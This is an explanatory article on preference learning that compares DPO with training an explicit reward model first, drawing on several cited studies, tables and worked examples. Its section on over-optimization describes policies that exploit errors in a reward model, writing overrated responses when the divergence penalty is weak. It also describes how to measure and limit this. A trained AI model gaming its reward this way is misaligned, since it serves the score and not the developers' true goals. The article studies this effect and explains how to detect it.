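With unlimited data, the better route depends on which network is too restricted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the following results, judging each policy by its true reward minus the divergence penalty:

| | Policy network can express the optimal policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
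| Reward model can express the true reward | Both routes reach the optimum | Two-stage route is at least as good |
| Reward model can't | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

In the last case, the routes tie if the two networks can express exactly the same rewards.

In practice, the reward model may be weak. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. But they argue that when the two are the same size, the policy has the harder task, because it writes one token at a time and must anticipate what will follow, while the reward model only scores finished responses.

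Suppose a response has a reward of 2 if it ends well and 0 if it ends badly. The reference policy reaches a good ending half the time after starting with "Yes", but only a tenth of the time after starting with "Well". With β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of "Yes" against "Well" by about 2.6, although the reward depends only on the ending. The policy therefore has to learn how the reference tends to continue after each word, as well as what people like.

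DPO can therefore need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n choices, the squared error scales as k log(d)/n for the explicit reward and d/n for DPO. They cite evidence that a good reward model may need only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, DPO's squared error would then be about 1.6 to 2.9 times the explicit reward's, ignoring the constants in the bounds. This advantage is useful but moderate, and it requires an estimator designed to find rewards that depend on few features, which ordinary reward model training doesn't do.

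Shi and colleagues also tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, using an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. The two-stage route beat DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, but DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last part of the reward model. In a separate test with between 1,000 and 9,000 training pairs, explicit rewards were more accurate than implicit ones when data were scarce. They think a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO in one of the original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

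### Accuracy on new responses

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model, so they might expect explicit and implicit rewards to be about equally accurate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this by training both kinds of reward from each of six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the same data and loss. The explicit reward came from a linear layer applied to the network's internal representation of the whole response, and the implicit reward from the usual log-ratio.

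The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked a new pair correctly, averaged over the six models. RewardMATH is a dataset of mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
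| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General instructions and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit rewards generalized much better to new wordings of familiar content. Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how a training step on one pair affects the reward of a response outside the data. For an explicit reward, the effect depends on whether the new response's internal representation is more like that of the chosen response or the rejected one. These representations capture much of a text's meaning, so the reward usually rises for a paraphrase of the chosen response too.

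The implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. If the chosen response begins with "Yes", training makes "Yes" more likely as the first token, which can lower the probability of "Sure", even though they mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the internal representations are held fixed, an implicit reward never does better than chance on tokens missing from the training data.

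They then tested four models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward learned to rank the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only 2% correctly. A dataset with only eight different responses is an extreme case, since a model can memorize the wordings. Still, anyone who uses an implicit reward to study what people value should check whether it ranks paraphrases the same way.

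Explicit rewards don't always do better. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

Explicit rewards did better on a more recent benchmark. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that each call for a particular style, then tested whether reward models could pick the matching response from four. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and chose the best of four 39.3% of the time. The DPO model from the same family, with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, scored 55.4% and 31.1%. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%, so neither model adapted very well to what the user wanted.

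### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation for the advantage of the two-stage route. In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one, which computer scientists call a generation–verification gap. A reward model only has to learn to check answers. If it learns a simple rule, the second stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can express.

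Their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts give this some support. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. Judging these summaries therefore seems fairly simple.

Razin and colleagues show that this can't explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. An implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, so a policy can give correct answers a higher reward than incorrect ones while almost never generating a correct answer. If β is 1, a reward advantage of 1 requires at most a 2.7-fold rise in the probability of a correct answer, for example from one in a billion to just under three in a billion.

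They tested the point on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every node once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check, but computer scientists believe they are hard to find. Models based on Pythia-1B learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the explicit rewards were right 98.0% of the time and the implicit ones 99.3%, although the policies behind the implicit rewards never generated a correct route. This also fits the explanation based on wording, since correct and incorrect routes list the same nodes in different orders and there are no synonyms to cause errors.

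The generation–verification gap may still affect the final policy's quality, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that can't write a route is useless as an assistant, even if it ranks routes perfectly and so works well as a reward model.

### Responses that nobody compared

The two routes also treat uncompared responses differently. In the earlier example, annotators chose a over b two times out of three and never saw c, so the DPO loss left the probability of c undetermined.

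An explicit reward model gives c a score based on its resemblance to other responses. With a uniform reference and β at 1, c gets 25% of the probability if its score equals that of b, and 95% if the model mistakenly scores it 4 units above b. The choices support neither score, so the two-stage route also relies on a guess. But the developer can inspect that guess before training the policy. The developer can then ask annotators to compare c with a, or cap the scores. Capping the score of c at 1 unit above b would limit its probability to 48%.

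Reinforcement learning also measures the divergence penalty on responses that the policy generates, so a drift towards c raises the penalty even if c isn't in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the advantage of the two-stage route, but they doubt it is the full explanation, because earlier studies added the same kind of penalty to DPO and didn't completely close the gap.

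### What fresh samples add

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of responses. In online or iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses during training, and a person or a model labels them. New labels from people add information about their preferences, but labels from an explicit reward model fitted to the original choices add none beyond what those choices already contained.

An explicit reward model can improve the policy even when it is fitted to the same choices that DPO uses. Swamy and colleagues started with one summarization model and one set of human choices. They ran ordinary DPO on the choices and also fitted a reward model to them. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary DPO. A round of online training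 also improved a policy that had already completed ordinary DPO, without any new human labels. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, so the larger number of training pairs doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

An explicit reward model may capture preferences more accurately than an implicit reward. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data with a large reward model, so they knew the true choice probabilities. They then fitted explicit and implicit rewards to the same labels, starting from the same Pythia models. The explicit rewards came closer to the true probabilities and were more accurate on the policy's own responses.

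Their method, DP3O, uses this advantage without generating any new responses. It replaces each recorded choice with a target that mixes that choice with the explicit model's predicted probability. If the target is 73%, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of about 1. With the recorded choice alone as the target, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train.

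*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the policy wrote new responses and found that fresh ones matter too. Every method trained Llama 3.1 8B with external labels, which came from either a program that checks mathematical answers or an existing reward model for general instructions. The comparison included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for its group. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

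| Method | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, responses from the starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps (mathematics) or 10 steps (instructions) | 58.9% | 81.6% |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

With fresh responses, the DPO loss did as well as GRPO on mathematics and better on AlpacaEval, so the loss itself wasn't the problem. On mathematics, it was enough to update the response-generating model every 100 steps, which makes training much easier to run in parallel. But none of these policies was trained directly on human choices, so the experiment compares ways of using an external score, not an implicit reward with an explicit one fitted to the same choices.

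Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is too restricted, online DPO can still do worse than the two-stage route, even with a sampling scheme designed to narrow the gap. When neither the policy nor the reward model can express the true reward, but both can express the same set of rewards, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and the two-stage route because it collects new preferences on responses from the current policy.

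### Changing a score and exploiting it

A developer can examine an explicit reward and change it before training a policy. They can add a paragraph of padding to good answers, see whether the scores rise, and subtract a length penalty if they do. They can also combine scores from separate rewards. Suppose one answer beats another by 2 on helpfulness and loses by 3 on safety. With equal weights it loses by 1, and with half the weight on safety it wins by 0.5. The developer can try both weightings without collecting new labels, although each score is still in units set by the noise in its own annotators' choices. With DPO, such changes usually require altering the training data or combining several trained policies.

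However, optimizing a score also favors the responses it overrates. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one in every thousand by 10 units. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes overrated responses 96% of the time. With β at 5, it writes them 0.7% of the time. A reward model that is right about 99.9% of responses can therefore still produce a bad policy if the penalty is weak.

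Researchers call this over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how that model's score changed as the policy moved away from its starting point. In those experiments, a divergence penalty raised the policy's learned score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true score, so the penalty helped only by keeping the policy from moving as far.

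Over-optimization can occur even without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it consistently in DPO, IPO and a related method at model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the performance of such methods commonly rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference. An implicit reward also contains errors, which a falling DPO loss does not reveal. With either kind of reward, the developer needs a separate check, such as new human judgments of the policy's latest responses.

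### When each route makes sense

DPO's main advantage is its simplicity. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes it as often easier to train and less compute-intensive than reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't have to generate and score new responses at every update. The survey also warns that a fixed set of responses may not contain the failures that appear when the model generates its own.

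The saving is largest when each response takes a lot of work to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that carry out research tasks, where one attempt can involve many steps. The developers had a model make several attempts at each task and a language model score them. They then paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Generating this data took a lot of work, but they only had to do it once, before training.

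DPO is a good choice when the developer mainly wants a better policy, the dataset covers the kinds of responses the policy will generate, and the available reward model is weak. It is also better suited to training all the parameters of a large network than to training only a few layers. Even when these conditions don't hold, DPO is a useful baseline, since a two-stage method that can't beat a well-tuned DPO model isn't worth the extra resources.

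An explicit reward is the better choice when the developer needs the score itself, wants to combine several goals, or expects the policy to produce responses unlike those in the data. It also makes sense when labels are scarce and judging a response is much simpler than writing one. The developer needs a way to check the score on new responses, because otherwise training will exploit errors in the score before the developer finds them.

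The results with DP3O suggest a compromise for developers who have the budget for a reward model but not for repeated sampling. They can fit an explicit reward, use its probabilities as softer labels and then run DPO on the original responses. Before deciding, a developer can fit both kinds of reward to the same choices and test them on held-out pairs, on paraphrases of those pairs and on the current policy's own responses. People have to label the policy's responses, but those labels are worth paying for because they add information that neither method can extract from the old choices.
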